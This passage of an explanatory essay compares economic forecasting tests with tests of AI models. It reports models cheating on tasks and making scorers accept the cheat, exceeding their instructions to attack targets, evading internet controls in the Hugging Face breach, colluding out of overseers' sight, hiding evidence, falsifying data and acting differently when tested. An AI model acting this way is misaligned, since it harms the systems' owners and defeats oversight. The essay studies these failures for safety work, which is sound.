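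The approach also fails if a programme has an effect that money doesn't capture. Todd and Wolpin give the example of welfare payments that some people are ashamed to accept. The behaviour of people who have never been offered welfare contains no information about this shame, so a model fitted to them will overestimate how many people sign up. Researchers could learn about the shame from the treated group, but would then have to use the control group to check the model.

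The Mexican test is much more informative than the experience of the 1970s because the villages were assigned to two groups at random. Both groups faced the same weather, prices and national news, so unless chance differences between the villages explain a wrong forecast, something is wrong with the model.

### Contests between the two kinds of model

Few studies have tested both kinds of model on the same forecasting task, and the results are mixed. In 1982 an American firm offered a bonus to employees over 55 who agreed to retire. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise fitted several models to earlier retirements and used them to forecast how many people would accept. Todd and Wolpin report that a model in which workers weigh the value of staying against that of leaving did better than a standard statistical one. The bonus was well outside the firm's past experience, so one would expect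 a model of decisions to help.

Michael Keane and Wolpin got a more even result when they used data on men aged 16 to 26 to forecast men's occupations between 27 and 44. Their model of forward-looking choice forecast white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but it forecast blue-collar employment worse. A version in which the men ignored the future gave implausible forecasts. Todd and Wolpin doubt that such a test separates good models from bad ones very well, because careers change with age in regular ways, and any model that includes those trends will get much of the forecast right.

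Economists can also tinker with either kind of model, adding features until it fits the data at hand for reasons that won't carry over to new data. Keeping some data back, as Todd and Wolpin did, guards against this, but a model fitted to half the data is less precise. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* describes the practice as appealing but not well grounded in theory. In a numerical example that Todd and Wolpin summarise, a policymaker who expected modellers to tinker did best by giving them data on only the treated group or only the control group, and keeping the other group's data for the test.

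## What tests have and have not predicted about AI models in use

The households in Lucas's example changed their spending once they understood that the government had changed its policy. A language model may likewise change its behaviour when its input suggests that it is being tested. Developers use test results to predict what a model will do for real users, so they need to know whether it can recognise a test and whether it then acts differently.

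### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) did this with 12 models and 13 benchmarks, and the models scored above 0.75 on the AUC-ROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing. An earlier benchmark used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best scores among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, but a model may not consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

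A second way to check whether a model recognises a test is to look for remarks about testing in what it writes, including its chain of thought. *EvalDetectBench* treats the result as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention testing less than 1% of the time.

The third way is to use an activation probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At every layer of the network, the researchers calculated

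direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "evaluator").

They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along this direction, then checked whether the scores separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. This probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they tried, but did worse than chance at several layers. Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, and the probe may have responded partly to that.

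Heidari and colleagues then collected three replies to each of 1,000 honesty questions, and another AI model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each reply showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's replies were rated 0. The ratings correlated only weakly with the probe's scores for the same prompts. The strongest correlation was 0.19, and a random direction reached 0.13 in the same model. The 0.19 slightly understates the match, because about 95% of that model's replies had the same rating, and even a perfect match would have given a correlation of only about 0.39. But an auditor who used the probe would still have picked mostly different prompts from one who read the replies.

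The researchers also added the evaluator pattern to the activations while the models wrote. This made the models talk more often about being tested, and raised the average rating by about 0.7 for one model and 0.2 for another. The experiment didn't measure whether the pattern makes models more honest.

Most of the evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested is increasing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used activation probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that the internal signal of this awareness grew steadily with size. Awareness also increased with training in one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied, where the share of replies showing any sign of it rose from 0.9% before chat training to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

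Developers report similar changes in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the same reasoning effort. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

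A model that knows it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. Researchers can check this by suppressing the internal signs of that awareness and rerunning the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of doing this with the model of the same name. Claude became modestly more willing to obey harmful instructions from the people who had set it up and to help with misuse, but most other results changed little.

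Anthropic offered two explanations. Claude may behave better when it notices a test, in which case the ordinary results underestimate how often it would help with misuse in practice. Or Claude may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. It would then do the same with real requests, and the suppression would have removed a safeguard that also applies to real users. thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. One could check, for example, whether the same internal signs appear when real users attempt misuse.

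The suppression also reduced Claude's stated awareness of being tested more than its unstated awareness. If some awareness remained, the modest change in behaviour may understate the importance of awareness.

Effects can be much larger in small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, combined removing test-like cues from prompts with suppressing the matching activations. The models' behaviour changed on an average of 70.58% of 200 prompts, more than with either method alone. But the researchers had chosen prompts with strong signs of awareness, so the figure doesn't show how often awareness affects an ordinary test. They also found that smaller models rely more on the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation. Removing test-like formatting may therefore do little to stop a large model from recognising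 a test.

### When a model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

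Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the testers discard the tasks it cheated on. How testers counted cheating made a very large difference to Sol's results.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
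| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which made that estimate extremely uncertain.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what somebody wants to predict. A company that wants to know how often it will receive working software should count cheating as failure. Scoring is harder for someone worried about what the model could do if it tried, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. METR concluded that Sol's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

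### The same model under other instructions

METR noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that instructions made a large difference in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it couldn't harm a real system.

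When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A developer who ran only the second version would have thought the behaviour very rare, but a customer who forgot to mention the internet might have seen it often.

A model can do well in one test and badly in another that measures a similar tendency. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard security problems and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. Without production safeguards and at the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Someone who knew only this result would not have expected Astra's 60 attacks in AISI's challenges. Both results may be correct, since the temptations were different. Neither test directly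 shows how often Astra will exceed its instructions in a third situation.

Astra often considered the possibility that AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the tests overstate the danger, but AISI couldn't tell how much this belief affected Astra's actions. AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they exceeded their instructions. A model's mistaken belief that it is being tested can therefore accompany real harm.

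Safeguards also change results. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases. With a policy on when to ask the user for approval, its rate fell to 8.0%, which makes Sol with the policy a quite different product from Sol without it, though both use the same weights. Astra's rate hardly changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### The Hugging Face incident

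In July 2026, OpenAI's models did something outside the laboratory that these tests were later designed to detect. During internal cybersecurity tests, they got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model of about Sol's size, running with reduced safeguards. Sol was also involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

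Earlier evidence had pointed in this direction. METR's report on Sol, published less than three weeks before, had described a model that exploited faults in its tests. It also mentioned incidents, disclosed to METR by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their closed environment. An alert in June didn't stop the evaluation.

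OpenAI therefore didn't need to understand the models' internals to know that they might leave their test environment, because the models had already done so. Their past behaviour was a useful warning of this, but OpenAI failed to act on it in time.

In June, METR had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that noticed and reported such things would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The incident makes this inference look weaker, because noticing a tendency in one agent didn't show how far it would go in a large group of agents.

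After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and Greenblatt, a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says that people had previously thought only one or two agents took part in the attack. The investigators counted about 700, and found that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

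The Next Web reports that OpenAI's own investigation found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Knowing this might have helped someone predict the behaviour, but neither a list of inputs and outputs nor a copy of the weights would include this information. An auditor would have needed access to information about how OpenAI made the models, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

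OpenAI built its test with the tempting target after the incident. Sol showed the behaviour in more than half the runs, so a few dozen trials would have been plenty to find it. The difficulty of detecting rare events therefore doesn't explain why nobody had measured it earlier. OpenAI used the hardest problems in the set for this test, and before July it hadn't combined such problems with a planted target. In a sample of these runs, 43% of Sol's chains of thought also included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. OpenAI says it is still developing tests of how agents communicate with each other.

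### Deciding whether to release a model

The best argument for testing is that it changes what developers do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. Developers can hold back a model that fails without a theory of how it works. A failure is also more conclusive than a clean record, because it shows the model can misbehave in at least one situation.

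Tests of ability have a similar advantage, provided that the model can't have memorized the answers. When Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of software attacks, OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training might have included the solutions. OpenAI then built a second benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A model can't fake such a discovery, although it can hide an ability during a test.

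To assess how Astra would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI relied partly on a simulation of its own coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks, kept the earlier part of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn while another AI model simulated the replies from software tools. A monitor then looked for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, but never for an action that was part of a larger harmful plan. By the 3/m rule, the rate of flags for such plans on similar tasks is below about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence.

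This is closer to real use than most tests, but it isn't a perfect copy. When a judge compared an original ending with Astra's new one, it mistook Astra's for the original 42.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

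A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. This can't explain all of OpenAI's results, because Astra also did better on tests that score actions. In one of these tests, after a second AI model blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

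In one of Apollo Research's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo still believed that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence either way about its alignment, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. The company said its alignment tests made it confident in the release even though monitors had become less able to follow the model's reasoning.

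### How developers use internal evidence

The evidence in the alignment section of Astra's system card comes from actions, answers and chains of thought. A chain of thought reveals more than a final answer, but reading it doesn't require access to activations. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations. It also says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results underline the need for audits that go beyond the chain of thought.

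Anthropic has used internal evidence more directly. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reports experimenting with three methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior": sparse autoencoders, AI models that describe activations in words, and graphs that trace how internal features contribute to an output. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

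Even so, Anthropic's overall judgement of Opus 4.6 is about how often the model misbehaved in tests. Methods that examine the model's internals mostly help interpret those tests, for example by checking whether the model's awareness of being tested changed the result. Neither company claims to have predicted a whole model's behaviour from its mechanisms.

METR thinks outside testers will eventually need more than the finished model. If later models misbehave less, they may have become safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't show which, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

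### Predicting what nobody can safely test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an extreme case, in which an AI system has a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers can't safely test whether it would refuse, because if it escaped, they might not get a second attempt. They have to infer the answer from how it behaves in situations that are safe to test. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Fewer situations are safe as models become more capable, because a model that is good enough at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in almost any situation.

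Carlsmith thinks behavioural evidence can still be useful. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. People judge each other mainly by behaviour, and researchers can study an AI model far more thoroughly than they can study a person. They can try huge numbers of inputs, change one detail at a time and repeat the tests after each stage of training. He thinks people may come to trust a roughly human-level AI more than they would trust a human to turn down a chance to take over the world.

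The argument for relying on interaction is weakest when a model is hiding its aims. Suppose one model follows instructions because it is trained to value doing so, and another follows them because it expects its developers to retrain it if it doesn't. They could give the same answers in every safe test, but only the second would stop following instructions when it no longer expected retraining. If investigators could read the two models' aims and reasoning, they could predict this difference without giving either model a chance to do harm. Someone using Dennett's intentional stance also predicts behavior from goals and beliefs, but has to assume what they are.

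Carlsmith sees a practical obstacle and a more basic one. The practical obstacle is that researchers can't be confident in such a prediction without an account of the model thorough enough to show that nothing important is missing, and current methods are very far from providing one. A feature that tracks whether a prompt looks like a test is much simpler than a motive. The more basic obstacle is that advanced models may think in concepts that people can't understand, and some of what a network does may have no description shorter than the network itself. Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of work by AI systems could help with the practical obstacle, and he considers internal methods useful even if they remain incomplete.

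Reading a model's chain of thought is currently the easiest way to follow its reasoning, but this works only if the text reflects that reasoning. OpenAI told models to write their chains of thought in unusual ways, such as avoiding certain words. When the chains of thought were roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a quiet, sunlit room and still answered a history question correctly. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task requires, so a monitor might still be able to see a plan too complicated to form without written reasoning.
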